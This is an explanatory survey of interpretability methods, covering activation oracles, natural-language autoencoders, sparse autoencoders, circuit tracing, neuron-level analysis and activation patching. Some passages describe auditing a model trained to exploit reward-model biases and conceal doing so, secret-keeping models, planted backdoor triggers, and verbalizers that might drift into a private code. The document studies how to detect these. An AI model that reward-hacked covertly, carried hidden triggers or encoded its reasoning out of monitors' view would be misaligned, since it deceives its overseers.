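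Training a model to answer questions about activations requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find because nobody can look up what an activation means. In *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues solved this by giving a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saving activations from the conversation that followed. A second model wrote questions and answers about the first model's behaviour, and the researchers trained a third model to answer those questions from the activations alone.

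Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. The mixture combined Pan's data, yes-or-no questions from seven existing collections (for instance, whether a statement is true), and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens immediately before or after those whose activations it received. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

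To insert an activation v, the researchers put a placeholder token in the reader's prompt, followed by the question. After the reader's second layer, they change the state h at the placeholder to

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where |h| is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). The inserted vector always has the same length as the state it joins, so activations from different layers don't overwhelm the reader or disappear.

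The team tested these oracles on models with secrets. One model gave hints about a word it had learned never to say. An oracle trained only on the original model's activations named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracles also did at least as well as the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret. In a fourth test, the team gave the oracle the change in a model's activations after further training. With the oracle's help, an automated investigator could typically identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. An earlier method did equally well but needed adjusting for each task.

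Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found the oracles less helpful in practice. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, they report testing the oracles on safety-related questions, with some success on tasks close to the training data but little elsewhere. Answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when asked for details, the oracles confidently made them up.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the poor scores arose because the oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, this gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than chance. But the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

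Bauer and colleagues blamed much of the vagueness on the LatentQA data, where the answer often can't be recovered from the activation, so the oracle learns to guess. They replaced it with questions about a model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut each piece in two and wrote a question about the second half that the first half's activations might answer but its text alone would not. This was the most useful of several changes, which together raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still often make things up. Even after further training on specific detection tasks, the oracles did no better than simple linear probes, so a researcher with a fixed question and labelled examples may as well use a probe.

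### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles depend on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They judged a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. In their system, a verbalizer writes the description and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation, and both are made from copies of the model under study.

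1. The researchers run the original model on a text, save one activation from a middle or late layer, and scale it to a length of 1.
2. They multiply it by a fixed constant and put it in the verbalizer's prompt in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, receives only the description. An extra trained layer turns its last state into a guess at the activation.
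4. The error is the squared distance between the guess and the original.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer affects the error only through its choice of words, which gradients can't pass through, so it uses reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

The procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the error kept falling. The team prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary writing also helped.

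The team measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor would score 0 if it always guessed the mean and 1 if it were perfect. Training on summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

To check for a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring facts about a user. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language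 model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests can compare verbalizers but don't show that a verbalizer is needed.

These systems also need a lot of computation. Training one for Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens of output, and the team considers longer conversations impractical to describe in full. A Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer to produce a list for the same activation.

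### The auditing benchmark

The hardest test was to find out why a model misbehaved. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

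The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the model and use various tools. To win, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list its odd behaviours. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors that couldn't search the training data won 12–15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor prompted the model into giving a strange recipe and found descriptions that attributed it to "known reward model biases".

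Even with the verbalizer, an auditor failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had also trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a relevant feature. The output of verbalizers trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward model, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When auditors could search only the early training documents, they often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the verbalizer didn't help.

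Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same hidden aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's word lists at the start of replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a normal model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. The Jacobian lens is an easy way to confirm a suspicion, though the researchers knew which words to look for.

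### Telling a true description from a plausible one

Descriptions often contain plainly false details. For one short poem, a verbalizer's description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a second model check such claims against the text, and found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the subject.

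Training on reconstruction doesn't remove these errors, and their rate stayed roughly flat as training went on. A likely reason is that a description naming the wrong Korean chronicle still helps the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most, followed by a false but related claim and then an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to use for judging any single claim.

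Anyone with the original text can catch an invented quotation, but a claim that the model suspects the user of lying is much harder to check, because the text doesn't show what the model suspects. The system translating the activation might recover a suspicious-sounding message from it and reason that any model would distrust that message, even if this one didn't. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to this problem, called text inversion, and notes that an oracle can also answer from its own knowledge because it is a capable language model.

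The best control for both problems is a fact that only the model under study has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of 100 invented people, then gave them only the words "My name is" and a name. The oracle had never been trained on these people, so if it could name someone's favourite food more often than chance, the information must have come from the activations. Oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore reading something beyond the text, but most of their answers were wrong and showed no sign of doubt.

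The auditing benchmark lacked this control. Its verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford study. When a description mentioned the study, the words may have come from those weights, prompted by a hint in the activation. This makes the result weaker evidence that the verbalizer accurately describes individual activations, though an auditor may not care, since the hidden motive is revealed either way.

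Questions add a further risk because they suggest answers. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions. But their verbalizers also had some prompting, since training began with summaries that were one model's guesses about what another would be thinking.

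Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues also used repetition as a filter, asking an oracle for a hidden word ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed. Requiring agreement removes random errors, but a mistaken assumption that the oracle makes every time will still get through.

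Evidence from a different method is more convincing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue, appeared in the message. When "vodka" was replaced with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples. Their prediction could have failed, and they checked it without the verbalizer.

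Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's state. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The plan in the description was therefore at least partly real, though some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

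For some claims, neither kind of check is decisive. Nobody can observe whether a model recognises a test without saying so, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only confirm that such readings rise and fall when they should. It is even harder to notice when a description leaves out something important. A model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, and so may a verbalizer made from that model, even where methods that work directly on the activations can detect it.

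## Breaking a network into parts that can be understood

To explain how a network computed an activation, and not just describe the activation accurately, researchers have to divide the network into parts, work out what each part does, and trace how the parts affect one another. They disagree about what the parts should be. In the early 2020s much of the field gave up on neurons, the obvious choice, and began training second networks to find better parts. In late 2026 several groups argued that this change had been largely unnecessary.

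### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The usual way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this with InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020) and found neurons that responded to things with no obvious connection. One responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

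Language models represent features differently in different layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be dedicated to a single feature of the wider context, such as the language of the text.

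The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a state has only two numbers and the network needs to record three concepts: sport, music and law. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

sport = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), law = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about sport gives the state (1, 0). To read off a concept, a later layer multiplies the state by the concept's direction, entry by entry, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The total is 1 for sport and −0.5 for both music and law, which becomes 0, so all three readings are correct. A text about sport and music gives the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for sport, 0.5 for music and 0 for law, so the network recovers the right concepts at half strength.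 If a text is about all three, the directions cancel out and the state is (0, 0), the same as for a text about none of them.

The scheme therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, any two appear together in one text in 10,000, so errors on those texts barely affect the network's overall performance. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn arrangements like this when the features are rare enough.

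In this example, the first number changes with all three concepts, so a researcher who studied it alone would see a mixture. But a mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose the network has only two concepts, with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each number still responds to both concepts, but the directions are perpendicular, so the network can read both concepts without error. The researcher can separate these two concepts by rotating the axes, whereas no choice of two axes would separate the three concepts in the first example.

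### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to recover the overlapping directions without knowing beforehand what they represent. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

1. The researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations h from one place in it.
2. An encoder turns each activation into a longer list of numbers, a = ReLU(E h + e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number is the strength of one dictionary entry.
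3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = D a + d. Each column of the matrix D is one entry's direction.
4. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to reduce the loss:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets its importance. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

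The entries come without names, so researchers gather the texts on which an entry is active and ask a person or a language model to label what those texts have in common, as the blogger Goedecke outlines. In 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of concepts this way in Claude Sonnet, then one of its deployed models.

Labels can be too vague to distinguish one entry from another. In a May 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers examined ten groups of three to five entries with similar descriptions. Only one entry in each group changed the model's answer when they multiplied its strength by a negative number. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three entries all seemed to be about blue, judging by the words they made more likely, but the texts that activated one of them weren't specifically about blue.

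The sparsity penalty also introduces distortions. In the two-number example, suppose the dictionary has the right three entries and λ is 0.1. Rebuilding the pure sport state exactly gives a total loss of 0.1, but setting sport's strength to 0.95 reduces it to 0.0975, so the autoencoder learns to underestimate the strength of every concept. Some later designs avoid this by limiting the number of active entries instead of penalising their strength. A state for sport and music together needs two entries at full strength, with a penalty of 0.2. A single fourth entry pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild the same state with a penalty of 0.1. If sport and music often appear together, training may therefore add a "sport and music" entry, even if the network itself always handles the two separately.

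Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct a model's internal states imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the autoencoder's version typically made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the change in loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. These figures are for the autoencoders of 2024, but any explanation built from dictionary entries leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible-looking entries from untrained networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, so a sensible label is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

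### Tracing an answer through the network

A dictionary for one layer lists what is present there without showing how the network computed it. To follow a computation, researchers use a variant called a transcoder. It takes the input to a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output, again using a few active entries, rather than rebuilding its own input. Those entries can then replace the block's neurons in the analysis.

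This lets researchers calculate how much one entry contributes to another. Suppose an entry in an early layer has strength 4. Its output vector is added to the residual stream, which an entry in a later layer takes input from. If multiplying the output vector by the later entry's input weights gives 0.5, the early entry adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the later one's total. An attribution graph maps these contributions for a single prompt, from the input tokens through the active entries to the predicted word. The full map is far too large to read, so the researchers then remove the links that matter least.

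Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a transcoder with 30 million entries, each of which could write to its own layer and all later ones. When the transcoder replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the model's top prediction matched the original only about half the time. For each graph, the researchers therefore kept the original attention weights and added a correction wherever the transcoder was wrong, to make the sums exactly right. The graphs therefore don't explain why a head attended where it did, and nobody can interpret the corrections.

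One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers sorted the active entries into groups by hand. Entries for Dallas contributed to a group for Texas, and entries for the word "capital" contributed to a group that makes the names of capital cities more likely. Both groups contributed to a third, which makes "Austin" more likely. Dallas also had a weaker direct link to Austin, so the model seems to combine a two-step inference with a memorised association.

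The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by changing that model's activations. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the group with entries for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, because the replacement should not have produced California's capital if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

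Tracing gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases came from that quarter. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, says that understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A current model's written reasoning can run to many thousands of words.

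### Google DeepMind's negative results

Researchers also hoped that dictionaries would be useful for practical tasks such as monitoring. If a dictionary breaks activations down into the model's own concepts, a detector built from those concepts might not depend on accidental features of its training data, and so might work better on unfamiliar data. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks.

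A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single dictionary entry did poorly even on the training data. A detector that combined about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had hoped. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations, so part of the problem was that the reconstructions had lost information the detector needed.

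After this, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon them. It later thought they were better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. Kenny Peng and colleagues, a separate group, made the same case in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). This makes sense because an auditor can search an autoencoder's dictionary for surprising entries without the labelled examples that a probe needs. Researchers still use dictionaries for this kind of exploration, and in June 2026 an Anthropic Fellows project was developing a version for activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation.

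### The return to neurons

A dictionary is worth training only if the network's own parts are hard to understand. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford challenged this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that explanations built from feed-forward neurons need no more parts than those built from dictionary entries. They then used gradients to trace computations through the neurons directly, without training a second network. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons responsible for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons.

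The idea reached a much larger audience in October, when Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which retracted his earlier reading of the evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He argues that the mixtures he and Olah found in InceptionV1 came mostly from an outdated design and weak tools. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

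Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused mixed neurons, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This is the most informative experiment in the essay because the two explanations predict different results. However, it relies on his judgement of what counts as one category, and it was done on a small image network.

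Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixtures in language models come from what he calls "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron begins responding to inputs related to those it already detects, then to inputs related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the beginning and end would think the neuron combined two unrelated things. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review similarly explains that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have in common.

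Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. In most current models, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and examines them separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also from 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

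The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the percentage counted as clean, since a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

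### Goodfire's measurements

Three weeks later, Goodfire published a more systematic study. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward block consists of many smaller ones and the model picks a few of them for each token. (Curt Tigges also led the earlier study of sentiment, and Cammarata is one of his co-authors here.)

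They first tested how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for every token. The model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Next, they traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". A neuron that takes part in two different computations has two modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Counting modes is a better test than checking whether the texts look alike to a reader, because texts that seem unrelated may require the same computation. The team says that some neurons really are polysemantic.

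Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A second model predicts from the description whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| The second model guesses the neuron's activation at each token, and its guesses replace the real values | 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron undone, for strong activations |
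| A model writes text intended to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The second test is the hardest, since a description has to be precise enough to stand in for the neuron. The first is fairly easy. A neuron for Colorado will seldom fire on random text, so even a description like "American places" could score well. Passages about Utah would better test whether the description is exact. The third test shows that a description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but not that it covers everything that does.

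### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic studied what neurons output, whereas most earlier research had focused on what makes them fire. A neuron always affects the network by multiplying one fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate these output vectors into words.

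One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates the difference between what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output. It fires for questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the inputs never mentioned John.

Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three objections to using neurons as the units of analysis. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that each layer has its own way of representing concepts. They moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third is that facts are spread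 over many neurons. They found this to be true, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

The 1% figure does not show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron could add one concept in one text, when its activation is positive, and a different concept in another, when its activation is negative, without ever adding both at once. The Jacobian lens may also have missed concepts that have no single token.

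*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on what made them fire and what they added to the output. These neurons could serve as detectors without labelled examples. They generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Google DeepMind had similar results with dictionaries.

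Neurons worked better for changing behaviour. Adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered models about as well as adding vectors derived by training. The neuron's vector is already in the weights, so obtaining it requires no further training.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an automated auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced, such as bad behaviour that a planted trigger sets off. They used the same approach to study whether "unlearning" methods remove dangerous knowledge or merely hide it.

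### How far the neuron results go

The reaction to Cammarata's essay was divided. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford told *MIT Technology Review* that it amounted to little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts is also critical of the alternative, sparse autoencoders, and had earlier mocked research on them in a set of comic verses called *Methodological disaster zone*. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture.

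In October, the language-model half of the essay rested on a preliminary audit, so "hunch" was a fair description of it. The November studies provide measurements that agree with what Arora and colleagues had found independently. It is now reasonable to believe that many feed-forward neurons in several open-weight models each have a few describable functions. The older belief that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures looks wrong for these models.

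Potts's other objection holds up better. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, raised a related one, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two figures measure different things. Someone could label every transistor in the MOS 6502 correctly and still not know how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Likewise, descriptions of single neurons don't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer, and they don't cover the attention heads. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

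Another objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a blogger writing as inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons had to be kept on each token to hold the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four model families that don't use a mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Goodfire's figure of about 8% therefore seems unusually favourable, and it also left out a set of neurons that the Qwen model uses on every token. But the number of neurons matters more than the share to somebody trying to follow a computation, and the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Judging by the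 models' published sizes, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to nearly 290,000.

It is also unclear how much damage a 2.9% rise in loss reflects. Average loss mostly measures performance on ordinary text, so a model could do well on it after losing the neurons it needs for a rare skill. Bushnaq had raised this problem in the debate over autoencoders, suggesting that if someone destroyed 95% of the circuits in GPT-4, the remaining 5% might still get most of the common predictions roughly right.

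Rare behaviour is also a problem for the descriptions. The blogger testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. Descriptions based on ordinary text may not help with that. Tigges and colleagues found that their Colorado neuron also has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a smaller sample of text could easily have missed. A neuron involved in a planted bad behaviour might have a mode that appears only with the trigger. Comparing the model with the original, as Shone and Dunlap do, can reveal such a change without the trigger, but only if the auditor has a copy from before the behaviour was planted.

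## Finding causes by removing and swapping activations

Probe scores and most descriptions of neurons come from observing a network as it runs, and observation can't show what the output depends on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues recount how researchers in the late 2010s used probes to compile a long catalogue of information present in activations, and they urge care about what that presence proves.

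An intervention can show what the output depends on. The researcher changes one activation during a run, lets the software recompute everything after it, and compares the output with that of a normal run. The input and the weights are the same in both runs, so the change must have caused any difference. Mueller and colleagues define the size of that difference as an indirect effect:

indirect effect = (output measure in the normal run) − (output measure with the activation set to another value)

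The result depends heavily on which other value the researcher chooses.

### Removing an activation

Ablation replaces an activation with a value that should carry no information about the input. The usual choices are zero, the activation's average over many texts, and its value on some other text. To remove a single direction u (of length 1) and leave the rest of the state alone, researchers subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

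h′ = h − (h · u) u

In the toy model, the positive review's state is (4, 1, 3), the sentiment direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the output score is the first number plus the third. The state lies 4.8 units along the direction. Subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves (1.12, 1, −0.84), and the score falls from 7 to 0.28. The other choices give different results:

| Value along the sentiment direction | New state | Score |
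|---|---|---|
| 4.8 (unchanged) | (4, 1, 3) | 7 |
| 0 | (1.12, 1, −0.84) | 0.28 |
| 2.3 (average of the two reviews) | (2.5, 1, 1) | 3.5 |
| −0.2 (from the negative review) | (1, 1, −1) | 0 |

Setting the activation to zero has almost the same effect here as inserting the negative review's value, so zero is not a neutral choice in this example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on an activation's usual level. They instead replaced activations with their averages over a set of reference texts, which removes whatever varies between those texts and keeps whatever is constant.

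Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. If v is the new value, m is the midpoint between an activation's values on two opposite texts, and Δ is the opposite text's value minus the original one, the "dose" is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the opposite text's value. In the toy model, m is 2.3 and Δ is −5, so setting the direction to zero gives a dose of −0.92. Replacing the activation with an average is neutral overall, but not for each pair of texts. When a pair's two values are close together, an average slightly off their midpoint gives a large dose. Two studies that report "removing" a component may therefore have changed it in quite different ways.

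### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a particular second text, which differs from the first in one chosen respect. It uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original text, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model processes the changed text.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the changed text again, but with one activation replaced by its saved value from the clean run.

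The researcher then calculates how much of the original output the patch restores:

recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (clean score − altered score)

Let the positive review be the clean text and the negative review be the altered text. The altered text has state (1, 1, −1) and score 0. Patching only the first number gives (4, 1, −1), which scores 3, so the recovery is 3/7. Patching only the third gives (1, 1, 3), which scores 4, so the recovery is 4/7. Patching only the middle number restores nothing.

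With a real model, the score is usually a logit difference, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda define it this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference to probability because probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere.

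The shares in the toy example add up to 100% only because the score is a plain sum. Suppose a later layer subtracts 4 from the sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The positive review then scores 3 and the negative one 0. Patching the first number gives a sum of 3 and patching the third gives a sum of 4, so both patched runs score 0. Patching either number alone therefore recovers 0% of the difference, although patching both recovers all of it. If the later layer instead caps the sum at 3, patching either number gives the full score of 3, so each has a share of 100% and the shares add up to 200%.

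Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a clean activation ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting an altered one ("noising") tests whether the clean activation is necessary. Each number is necessary but not sufficient in the version with the threshold, and sufficient but not necessary in the version with the cap.

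Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, by assuming that the score changes at a constant rate throughout the swap. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error in these estimates, and recommends measuring a few components exactly.

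### The indirect-object circuit

Patching became well known through two studies from 2022. Meng, Bau and colleagues studied factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They added random noise to the words naming a sentence's subject, restored one activation at a time, and found that the middle layers at the subject's last token mattered most. (Whether locating a fact helps anyone to edit it is a separate question.)

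Wang and colleagues traced a whole behaviour through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences like this, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. To make the altered texts, the researchers replaced the names in these sentences with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

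Ordinary patching doesn't show whether a head affects the output directly or through later heads. To separate these effects, the team introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on the altered text, but only along chosen routes. To test the direct route to the output, they let the change pass through the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks but not through any other attention head. They then worked backwards from the answer.

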